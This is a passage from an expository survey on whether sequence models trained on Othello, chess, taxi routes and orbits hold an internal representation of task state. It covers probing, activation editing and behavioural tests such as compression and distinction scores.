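His baseline threatens claims about task states much less when the state depends on the order of events. If the coin starts under A, swapping A and B and then B and C leaves it under C, while the same swaps in reverse order leave it under B. The averaged word vectors are identical for the two texts. After two or more random swaps, a linear probe on those averages can do no better than chance, for the same reason that it can't read the coin's position from the raw list. The Alchemy beakers were vulnerable because most of their final states didn't depend on order.

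### What decodability alone supports

Suppose a linear probe finds the coin's position after the fifth swap in texts whose histories were not in its own training data, and fails on word vectors and on an untrained network's activations. Then the model's activations at that layer and token contain the position in an easily readable form, and the model's training put it there. Correct final answers can't establish this, because a model can give them without ever having had the halfway position. But correct answers across many new texts do show that information about the state reaches the output, while the probe shows only that the information was available at one point in the computation.

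A failed probe is also easy to over-interpret. Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the information, but this holds only for information in a form the probe can read. For example, a linear probe can't read the total in the cup game's alternating-sum shortcut, although the network's answers are always right.

Being able to decode the state from a model's activations doesn't by itself show that the model uses it. Showing that requires editing the activations and checking that the output changes to match, as Li, Nye and Andreas did with a model's representations of beakers.

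## Reading and editing the board inside game-playing models

The beaker edits could transfer only one fact, that a beaker was empty. Board games allow a more precise test, because changing one square changes which moves are legal, and researchers can work out the new legal moves from the rules in advance.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), three of whom later wrote the definition of a world model described earlier, ran this test in *Emergent World Representations* on Othello, a simpler game than chess. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs. Every move has to trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Suppose Black opens at C5. This traps White's disc on D5 between C5 and Black's disc on E5, so D5 turns black. White replies at C6,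 which traps D5 on the diagonal between C6 and White's disc on E4, and D5 turns white again. The record of this game is "C5 C6", so D5 does not appear in it even though its disc has changed colour twice.

### Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style model, Othello-GPT, from scratch on records of moves in Othello games. It had 8 layers and represented each token with 512 numbers. Its vocabulary was the 60 squares on which players can place a disc, and nothing in the input showed that the squares form a grid. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

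"Emergent World Representations" tested for memorisation by removing every Othello game that opens at C5, a quarter of the possible games, and training another model on 20 million of the rest. The model's top prediction on unseen games was still an illegal move only 0.02% of the time, so it wasn't repeating memorised games. But this test only checks the top prediction, and the tests of whole sequences in a later section are harder to pass.

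They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates between 20.4% and 23.1% depending on the layer. Halfway through a full game, 34 of the 64 squares hold a disc, so a probe that identified the occupied squares but guessed their colours at random would get about 27% of squares wrong. Linear probes on an untrained network did about the same (26.7% at best). Occupied squares are easy to find, since a square is occupied once its name has appeared in the list. So the linear probes on the trained model seem to have learned little about colour. Small non-linear probes did far better, with an error rate of 1.7% after the seventh layer, against 25.4% at best on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially non-linear form.

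To find out whether the model uses this board, they edited it. If *p* is the probe, *x* the activation vector at the latest move and *B′* the board they wanted the probe to read, they changed *x* in small steps that reduced the probe's error *L*:

$$x' \leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

The step size is α. An edit at one layer was unlikely to last, because later layers would attend to the earlier moves and bring in information from the original board. The researchers therefore edited the fourth layer and every layer after it.

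In the example game, after Black opens at C5, White has three legal replies: C4, C6 and E6. If D5 were white instead of black, the legal replies would be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. A successful edit of D5 must therefore remove C6 and add B5, D3 and F5. No legal game reaches the edited board, because Black's move to C5 would have trapped nothing.

Li and colleagues tried 1,000 edits that led to boards a real game could reach and 1,000 that led to boards it couldn't. If the edited board had *N* legal moves, they compared those moves with the model's top *N* predictions, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The average number of errors was 0.12 on reachable boards, compared with 2.68 without the edit, and 0.06 on unreachable boards, compared with 2.59. Because the two lists have the same length, the model misses a legal move for each illegal one it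 includes, so any wrong set of moves has at least two errors. At least 94% of the edits that led to reachable boards must therefore have produced exactly the right set of moves.

Because the list of moves stayed the same throughout, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats such results as strong evidence that the model uses an internal stand-in for the board. Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn and measured how much this lowered the probability of the model's chosen move. In the version trained on random games, the squares that affected this probability were almost always the ones that made the move legal.

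### Mine and theirs

Othello-GPT's representation of the board turned out to be linear. Neel Nanda first reported this in a blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested it in detail in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The model records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than whether it is black or white. After C5, D5 is black and White is to move. After C6, D5 is white and Black is to move, so the disc on D5 is "theirs" at both points even though its colour has changed.

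Suppose *m* is 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs", and *t* is 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when the product *mt* is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can only compute a sum such as *am* + *bt* + *k*. If the sum is positive for every black disc, then *a* + *b* + *k* and −*a* − *b* + *k* are both positive, and adding them shows that *k* is positive. If the sum is negative for every white disc, the same reasoning shows that *k* is negative. No weights can meet both conditions, so the probe can't separate black discs from white ones even if the activations contain *m* and *t* perfectly.

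The table gives the percentage of squares each kind of probe classified correctly at different depths in the same network. Always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game would score 61.8%.

| Probe | Earliest point | Two layers later | Four layers later | Six layers later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63.4 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
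| Linear: mine, theirs or empty | 90.9 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

A non-linear probe can multiply two facts together, so it may have computed part of what Li and colleagues credited to the model. The linear probe had failed because its labels described the board in the wrong terms. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, and Friedman and Duede count it against probing in general. It certainly weakens negative results, since a probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels. But here the model's behaviour was a good reason to keep looking, because a model that almost never makes an illegal move must be getting information about the colours from somewhere.

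The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's own vector for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to the activations at each layer, without a step-by-step search. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per board, about as many as the earlier method, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

One of their results complicates this account. If the model works out the board and then reads the legal moves from it, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the 30th move, the moves often appeared first, even when the researchers required only 90% of the board to be right. This may be because most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board still worked in this half of the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The researchers suspect that the model has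 several circuits for finding legal moves, some of which don't need the whole board.

### Chess, and the strength of the players

These methods had worked poorly on the Othello model trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, wondered whether that model had seen too few games. He trained models with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human chess games, one character at a time. Their moves were legal 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. In a sample of 100 games played by the model, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

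His linear probes sorted each square into one of 13 classes (empty, or one of six kinds of piece for either player). They classified 99.1% of squares correctly in the smaller model and 99.6% in the larger one, compared with about 75% in untrained networks.

These figures are less impressive for whole boards. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, an earlier post on the same project, the figure was 99.2% of squares. If errors on different squares were independent, the probe would get a whole board right with probability

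$$0.992^{64}\approx 0.60$$

If errors were independent, the paper's figures would mean that 56% of boards are entirely right for the smaller model and 77% for the larger one, but errors probably aren't independent. An accuracy of 99.2% means an average of 0.51 wrong squares per board. If no board had more than one wrong square, about 49% of boards would be entirely right. That is the lowest possible figure, and it is close to the 50% that a reader suggested in a comment on the post. If errors came in pairs, as when a probe puts a knight on the wrong square and marks its real square as empty, about 74% would be entirely right.

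The models made legal moves far more often than that. The two results are consistent, since whether a move is legal usually depends on only a few squares. The models may also represent the board more accurately than the probe reads it. But reading 99.2% of squares correctly doesn't mean the probe recovered the complete task state 99.2% of the time.

Karvonen edited the board by removing a piece the model was about to move. For example, he subtracted the probe's vector for "my pawn on C2" from the activations without changing the text. He then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions. Without the edit, about 41% of the moves were legal on the board with the piece missing. With it, 90.4% were legal for the smaller model and 92.0% for the larger one.

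In the smaller model, single-layer edits worked best in the middle layers. After an edit to the fifth layer, 85.5% of moves were legal, compared with 42.5% after an edit to the last layer. The last-layer result was hardly better than with no edit, which would make sense if the model had already computed its move by then.

He also probed for the players' Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. Elo isn't part of the task state, because it doesn't affect which moves are legal, but it helps to predict which legal move comes next. A probe on the larger model could separate players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. He then subtracted the average activations in 2,000 games between weak players from those in 2,000 games between strong ones, and added the difference to the model's activations while it played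 the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level. This raised the larger model's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting the difference instead lowered it to 11.9%.

The effect was much larger when games began with 20 random moves. The larger model won 16.7% of these games, and adding the vector raised this to 43.2%. The strength probe classified 99.4% of them as weak play, so the model was probably losing partly because it was predicting what weak players would do. Someone who looked only at its win rate would have underestimated how well it could play.

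### A patchwork of rules

Othello-GPT has 8 layers, while a game can last 60 moves, so the model can't work out the board one move at a time. It must use some shortcut, as the small transformers that Liu, Ash and colleagues trained seem to do. One candidate is a large collection of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, which other researchers had decoded in 2024, that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if B4 and C4 are occupied and the last move was A4.

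The rule is often right. If a disc played on A4 traps B4 and C4 against a disc on D4, then B4, C4 and D4 all belong to the player who moved. But if B4 already belonged to that player, the move traps nothing along this line, and C4 may still be the other player's. Some other part of the network then has to correct the mistake. On this view, the model has learned a *bag of heuristics*, many unreliable rules about a few squares each, which together usually give the right board.

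Such rules would compete with the claim that the model represents the board only if they went straight from the list of moves to the legal replies, without working out the board in between. The A4 rule produces part of the board, so it describes how the model builds its representation.

Singh and colleagues studied neurons in later layers, which seem to read the board state. They tried to predict each neuron's activation with a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about which squares are mine, theirs or empty, what the last move was, and which discs it flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activation. The model still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with the output of their trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons.

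Neurons like these may implement the exact rules of Othello rather than heuristics. A move to an empty A1 is legal if, for instance, B1 holds an opponent's piece and C1 holds the player's own. There are 960 such patterns across all straight lines for the 60 playable squares. A layer of 2,048 neurons has room for one neuron per pattern, and a network built that way would apply the rules perfectly. It would look like a patchwork of heuristics, although each neuron would detect a pattern of pieces on the board.

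These rules only partly describe the real model. For each of 48 squares away from the centre, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons tied to one pattern that makes the square legal. The square's probability dropped below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the square legal, compared with 0.76% where a different pattern did. So the neurons do roughly what their trees describe, but in most cases something else kept the move available. Singh and colleagues also point out that in 2025 Maar found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, which rules of this kind don't cover.

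The heuristics are compatible with the claim that the model represents the current state, since the board is in the activations and edits to it change the moves. But they weaken the claim that the model represents how actions change the state, because hundreds of rules tied to particular squares fall well short of the single rule about trapping discs that a person would learn. A model that relies on such rules may make mistakes in rare positions they don't cover. *MetaOthello* (2026) provides some evidence that a network can represent the state separately from how actions change it. In transformers trained on both ordinary Othello and a variant with different rules, edits using one game's probe worked nearly as well on the other game's boards as edits using that other game's own probe.

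### Other model families

Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) tested whether these findings depend on one small model design. They trained seven kinds of model on Othello games: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%.

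One study compared models without probing for the board. The researchers learned a linear map from one model's activations to another's, then measured how similar the mapped activations were to the second model's on the same games. Similarity ranged from about 69% to 97%, which they consider stronger evidence of a shared board than earlier probes had given.

Similar activations in two models don't seem to show that both represent the board, because both could be encoding the same list of moves. The models in the comparison had also seen only 20,000 games. BART and Mistral were the most similar pair, at 97.2% on random games, but at that stage of training 31.7% of BART's top predictions and 34.4% of Mistral's were illegal. Models can therefore be highly similar even when they often get the board wrong. The results show that very different models can learn to play legally, but the evidence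 that they use an internal board still comes from edits to particular networks.

### What an edit adds to a probe

Editing a model's activations tests a claim about what the network uses, which a probe's accuracy does not. If the model uses certain activations to represent D5 as black, changing them to represent D5 as white should make it predict one particular new set of legal moves, but the edit may fail to do this.

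Random changes to activations might also disturb a model's moves, so an edit needs a control. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) reports about half a million edits to a 12-layer chess model. Most of them removed the piece that the model was about to move, as Karvonen had done. Without an edit, the model gave an average of 41.0% of its probability to moves that were legal on the altered board. Edits with a linear probe's vector raised this to 88.8%. Random vectors of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vector, so the direction of the change clearly mattered, not only its size.

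In one example, the moves were e2e4 d7d5, and the model gave 75.8% of its probability to moving the pawn on e4, which could capture on d5. Davis and colleagues edited the activations to represent the position after 1. e4 e5 instead, with Black's d-pawn back on d7 and the e-pawn on e5. White's e4 pawn can't move in that position, and the model now gave 76% of its probability to moving the pawn on d2. That move is legal, but most players would bring out a knight. So the edit seems to have changed which moves the model treated as legal without making it respond quite as it would to the real position.

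They also tested whether the activations depend on the position or on the moves that led to it. Activations were more alike for different games that had reached the same position than for unrelated positions. The difference grew from about half a standard deviation in the early layers to more than five in some of the deepest. We would expect this if the model used the move history to build a representation of the board. But games that reach the same position usually share many moves, which would make their activations similar anyway.

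An edit can also change more than intended. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, flipped the disc on A1 in an Othello model's internal board, which should not have affected the legal moves. The edit also flipped B2, because the probe's vectors for the two squares overlapped, and the model then gave a low probability to a legal move. Karvonen found a similar effect in chess, where deleting one pawn made the others less distinct.

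Baldwin avoided this overlap by replacing the whole board at once. He used the probe in reverse to compute an activation vector for the board of a different game, then replaced all 512 activation values at the latest move with that vector. The model mostly predicted moves that were legal in the other game, which is surprising because the edit erases any information at that point that the board doesn't capture. Across roughly 28,000 trials, the edit worked best after layers 4 and 5, although the probes were most accurate at layer 6.

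These experiments all measure how editing the board changes the model's next move. They don't show that the model builds its next board from the current one, as the variable program does with the coin. In a transformer, the early layers at the next move can't use what the later layers computed at this one, so a board finished in layer 6 can't be an input to the next board in layer 4. The model may use its board to choose a move and then work out the next board largely from the list of moves again.

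### Edits outside the normal range

A more serious worry is that an edit can create activations that no real text would produce, and the network may respond in ways it otherwise never would. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common editing methods push activations outside their natural range. This is often harmless because the later layers ignore the difference, but they constructed a small network to show when it is harmful.

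The network sorts four-number inputs into class A or class B, and chooses A whenever any of its three units is active. One of the units computes

$$\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)$$

The natural inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. This unit is zero for all four. To turn a B into an A, a researcher might add the difference between the average A and the average B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input then becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's value is 0.5, the other two units are zero, and the network answers A. The edit changes the answer only through a unit that has no role in how the network normally recognises an A.

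Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this could happen in real language models. They planted extra pathways in four models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B, that stayed silent on every ordinary test sentence. They then edited activations to try to change, for example, whether a model continued with "he" or "she". One editing method searches for the direction in the activations that best produces the desired answer. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways made individual neurons behave unusually, between 81% and 100% of this method's successes relied mainly on those pathways. An edited vector's distance from the nearest natural vector was worse than chance at identifying these cases in every model on that task.

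The same researchers also looked for the problem in unaltered models. It was rare in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons behaving outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a task about singular and plural verbs looked suspicious when they excluded the directions that normally carry the answer from the search. These figures may be too low, because their check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range.

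The board edits are less exposed to this problem than a search for whatever changes the output. Li and colleagues trained their probes on boards and never on the model's next moves, so they didn't select directions for producing the right moves. A hidden pathway would also have to yield the correct full set of legal moves on almost all of 2,000 boards. Choices made after training the probe can bring the risk back. Karvonen's edits succeeded about 98% of the time when he tried several strengths in each position and counted a success if any of them gave legal moves, which amounts to searching for the desired output. Very strong edits made Davis and colleagues' model produce nonsense, and *MetaOthello* notes that editing every layer at once may go too far.

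An edit can also show that a model responds to a board without showing how much the model relies on that board when its activations are not edited. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), for example, reports only a weak causal link between the board a probe reads from a chess model and the moves the model predicts.

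## When probes and behaviour disagree

Most of the evidence so far concerns a model's next move, and a model can get almost every next move right while tracking the state badly. Several models fail the whole-sequence tests in this section, even though a probe can read the state from their activations almost perfectly. One model passes these tests although a badly chosen probe would have suggested that it doesn't represent the state.

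### Why nearly perfect is not enough

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the world behind a text as a finite automaton, like the ones for which Liu, Ash and colleagues found shortcuts. A sequence enters a dead-end state with its first illegal token and never leaves it. The model *allows* a token if it gives that token more than some small probability. The model *recovers* the automaton if, after every legal history, it allows exactly the legal continuations of every length.

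If a model always allows exactly the legal next tokens, one can rebuild the automaton from its outputs. Such a model also allows exactly the legal sequences, because a sequence is legal exactly when each token is legal after the ones before it. Two histories belong to the same group if the model allows the same continuations after both. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees that there are as many groups as the smallest automaton has states, and adding a token to a history shows which group leads to which. Like the theorem about general agents, this result concerns the model's outputs and implies nothing about its activations.

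Nearly perfect prediction guarantees much less. Suppose two players drop disks into a grid with 7 columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A move is legal unless its column is full, so the task state is the number of disks in each column. Now take a model that gives every column a probability of one seventh, whatever has happened. It has no information about the board. But a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of boards with no full column is

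$$\left(\tfrac{1000}{1001}\right)^7\approx 0.993$$

On more than 99% of boards, any move this model makes is legal.

Exposing a model that confuses two states can require looking more than one move ahead. If column 3 has room for four more disks on one Connect Four board and three on another, every next move may be legal on both, but dropping four consecutive disks into column 3 is legal only on the first. Vafa and colleagues call the shortest continuations that are legal from one state and illegal from another the *Myhill–Nerode boundary* between them. Texts that track a coin under shuffled cups have such boundaries too. Any swap is legal wherever the coin is, so a model that ignores the coin can write legal swaps forever. Its error can appear only in the last word of a sentence such as "The coin is now under cup A".

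### Two scores

The *compression* score compares what the model allows after two histories that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same street corner. The same continuations are legal after both, so the model makes an error if it allows a continuation after only one of them. This directly tests the behavioural argument's condition that the output depends on the history only through the state.

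The *distinction* scores use histories *s*₁ and *s*₂ that lead to different states *q*₁ and *q*₂. Write *B* for the true boundary and *D* for all the continuations, of any length, that are legal from *q*₁ but not from *q*₂. Write *B*ₘ and *D*ₘ for the same two sets according to the model. Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B\cap D_m|}{|B|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|B_m\cap D|}{|B_m|}$$

Recall is the share of the real differences that the model detects, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The uniform column model has a recall of zero because it allows everything after every history. These scores can be computed from the model's output probabilities alone, so they are behavioural evidence.

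### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan's streets as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, and trained GPT-2-style models on routes through it. Each route is written as a start and a destination, followed by a list of compass directions. The task state is the current intersection and the destination. One model was trained on the shortest routes for real taxi rides, another on the shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks.

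Between 96% and 99% of the routes the three models wrote for new pairs of places were valid, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. The table compares the usual tests with the new scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Routes in training | Legal next turn | Linear probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
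| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| None (untrained model) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first two models, which had low scores, also handled detours poorly. In a second experiment, each turn a model chose had some chance of being replaced by a random legal turn, and the model had to continue from there. With a 1% chance per turn, the shortest-route model's valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance they fell to 8%. Routes in this training set have about 38 turns, so at 1% per turn about 68% of routes should have no detour. The 69% result is therefore about what we would expect if almost every detour ruined the route. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced.

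Variety in the training routes seems to matter more than the amount of data or the number of weights. The random-walk model handled detours better than the shortest-route model, and it also had far more training data and more weights. But the traffic model had as many weights as the random-walk model and about 14 times the shortest-route model's data, and it handled detours no better than the shortest-route model.

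Even the random-walk model's errors were not random. Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 of its routes and drew the street map that would make as many of them valid as possible. The map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. When they randomly corrupted correct routes at the same error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's.

### How far to trust the scores

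A model with a perfect map could still do badly on the distinction scores. If it proposes only shortest routes, it gives a low probability to legal but pointless turns, and the scores count those turns as ones the model treats as illegal. This objection does not apply to the compression score, since a perfect planner would propose the same turns after any two routes to the same place. But even the compression score is harder to interpret for models of human behaviour. Two orders of moves that reach the same chess position may suggest players of different strength, and a good predictor should take that into account.

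Compression is also a very strict test. For each pair of histories, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations and counted a single disagreement as failure. If each continuation has 25 turns, each pair has 750 chances to fail, so a disagreement on one turn in a thousand would fail about half the pairs. The random-walk model passed about half, though it scored 100% on next turns alone.

The result also depends on the threshold for allowing a turn. The table gives scores from a smaller run with four thresholds.

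| Minimum probability | Random walks: compression | Random walks: recall | Shortest routes: compression | Shortest routes: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

No threshold gives either model perfect scores. But at 0.0001 the random-walk model looks rather good, and it fails on half the states at only one threshold. The shortest-route model looks bad at every threshold, and it also does badly on the detour test, which doesn't use a threshold.

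The shortest-route model's probe accuracy of 0.91 may not conflict with its compression score of 0.10. The probe's accuracy seems to come from ordinary routes, whereas the histories in the compression test come from random walks, which look very different from shortest routes. Perhaps the probe would also fail on random walks, in which case the activations contain the location on familiar routes but not elsewhere.

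### Othello, logic puzzles and newer tests

The same scores separate the two Othello models that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When each of a model's moves had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal move, the first model completed 97% of games legally and the second completed 5%. Editing the internal board representation also worked well in the first model and poorly in the second, so here a test of outputs alone ranked the models in the same order as the internal evidence.

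Vafa and colleagues also gave logic puzzles about seating three people to language models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, a test that compared its verdicts on five further statements after two equivalent sets of clues and counted any mismatch as a failure. If errors are independent, a model that judges about 84% of single statements correctly would score 0.21. These figures don't describe current models.

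Newer tests still judge a state by what it permits. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) scores a model's reconstructed chess position by which moves would be legal from it, so a misplaced piece lowers the score more when it changes those moves. GPT-4o's reconstructions got worse as games got longer. The 2026 models in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* do much better, but they also get worse with length when an update depends on a variable's own value, such as adding 5 to it. Both tests measure models' answers without comparing them with a probe.

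### What a model learns next

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a trained model learns a new task. They gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model further on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its predictions for other games, repeating this with 100 sets of labels. If the model relies on the board state to learn the task, it should make the same prediction for two games that reach the same board, and often different predictions for games that reach different boards.

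On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training gave no advantage on this test. This is weaker evidence against an internal board than it seems, because a network whose activations contain both the board and the list of moves can learn the test's new labels from either.

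A further result suggests that such models may recover only enough of the board to choose a move. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Recovering only part of the board can be a good strategy for a transformer, since it can go back to the earlier moves if the other squares start to matter.

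The same study trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and the model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet, the formula that best fitted its answers was nonsense and differed for each of five samples of solar systems.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to the input format. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, and had learned only roughly which tokens were close together in space. With ordinary numbers as input, the results of linear probing depended on how many positions the model received. When it received only the last two, a probe recovered the force almost exactly (R² about 0.999). When it received 100, a probe recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but the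 shape of the ellipse almost exactly (0.998), and the model's predictions were more accurate.

In Liu and colleagues' setup, the sun's pull is always the same, so the ellipse, the planet's position and its direction of travel determine the whole future orbit. A researcher who probed only for force would have rated the better predictor lower because it encoded a different but adequate description. Liu and colleagues didn't edit the activations, though, so their results show what the models encode but not what the models use.

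### An opponent that looks for mistakes

András Balogh and Márk Jelasity's *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* sets a more modest standard for chess models. A model is *sound* if it never continues a legal game with an illegal move. It doesn't have to allow every legal move, so it isn't penalised for preferring good moves, and the test needs no probability threshold.

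The researchers trained 24 models with the GPT-2 design, using six collections of games and four training methods. Half the models learned to predict the next token, and half learned to spread their probability over all legal next tokens. Within each group, the researchers trained half the models jointly with a linear board probe, which pushed those models to make the board readable.

Each model then played Black against an adversary that made only legal moves, starting from 1,000 openings of ten moves. The strongest adversary tries every legal move *a* after the game so far, *h*, and plays the one after which the model gives the most probability to some illegal reply *b*:

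$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\ \text{legal}}\;\max_{b\ \text{illegal}}\;\Pr(b\mid h,a)$$

It wins if the model ever replies with an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over. The table shows three of the models trained to predict the next token. Lichess is a website where people play chess.

| Training games | Legal moves on unseen games | Failures against random legal moves | Failures against the strongest adversary |
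|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67.3% | 97.2% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 99.9% | 10.7% | about 39% |

The Lichess model looked fairly safe only when games began with familiar openings. When they began with 60 random legal moves, the strongest adversary won 86.4% of the time. None of the 24 models was sound, and 24 more with the newer LLaMA design failed in the same ways.

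Some of these failures have little to do with the board. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many models broke down abruptly once a game passed that point. GPT-2-style models learn a separate vector for each place in the text, so the vectors for places that never occurred in training are untrained. The strongest adversary usually caused a mistake before games got that long. Its games against the model trained on 10 million random games lasted about 52 moves after the opening on average. But in 50.2% of all its games against that model, the mistake was a false prediction that the game had ended, and in 44.5% it was an illegal move.

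### Is the readable board the one the model uses?

The clearest disagreement between probing and behaviour comes from probes that Balogh and Jelasity trained together with the models. For the model trained on 10 million random games, the probe read practically every square correctly, but training with it did not make the model's moves more reliable. The strongest adversary won 97.6% of games, against 97.2% without the probe.

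They also looked for a link between the probe's errors and the model's illegal moves in other ways. One adversary chose the moves that most confused the probe. It made the probe's board wrong, but was often worse at forcing illegal moves than a random opponent. When it did force one, the move was usually illegal on the probe's mistaken board too, so the mistaken board couldn't explain it.

Balogh and Jelasity also compared gradients. At the last layer, they computed the change to the activations that would most reduce the probe's error, and the change that would most reduce the model's error in predicting the next token. The average cosine between the two was at most 0.034, so the directions were nearly at right angles. They concluded that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the activations and that the board has a limited causal role.

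That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because only the last layer was probed. After that layer, only the final step that turns activations into token scores could use a board representation, and Karvonen's edits to a chess model hardly worked at the last layer either. A model that used its board representation in layer 6 could pass all of these tests for independence at layer 12. The two gradients could also be unrelated because a well-trained model already gives illegal moves little probability. Its remaining error is mostly about which legal move the player preferred, and correcting the probe's prediction for a square needn't reduce that error.

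The illegal moves may have another explanation. Many involved a piece that couldn't move, for instance because it was blocked or the player had to respond to a check, and the models trained on random games had the most trouble with kings. Whether a king may move depends on which squares the opponent attacks. A model could represent the position correctly and still work out those attacks badly. That would be a fault in how it uses the state, or in the rules it learned, and a probe for the pieces would not reveal it.

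To choose between these explanations, one could edit the model's representation of the board in the middle layers during games that the adversary is winning. If correcting a wrong square there prevented the illegal reply, the model would be using that representation, and the error in it would have caused the reply. If the representation was already correct, the error would come from later computation.

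### Four combinations

A model can pass or fail behavioural tests like these whether or not a probe succeeds. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations and what it supports.

| Probe finds the state | Behaviour survives hard tests | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Othello model trained on random games, with a linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" | The activations contain the state and the outputs track it. Only edits can show that one depends on the other. |
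| Yes | No | Chess model trained on 10 million random games together with a board probe | The activations contain the state, but the moves don't reliably follow from it. The model may use something else, or use the state badly. |
| No | Yes | The same Othello model, with a linear probe for black and white | The outputs track the state. The probe probably has the wrong labels, layer or form. |
| No | No | Chess model trained on 500,000 random games, whose probe identified about 60% of pieces | Nothing supports a full record of the state, though part of one may exist. |

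The Othello model appears twice in the table because its place depends on the probe. Behavioural results also depend on the test, and the Lichess model would look much sounder if tested only on ordinary openings. Still, a "no" for behaviour is more conclusive than a "no" for a probe, because an illegal move disproves the claim that the outputs always track the state.

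## State in large general-purpose models

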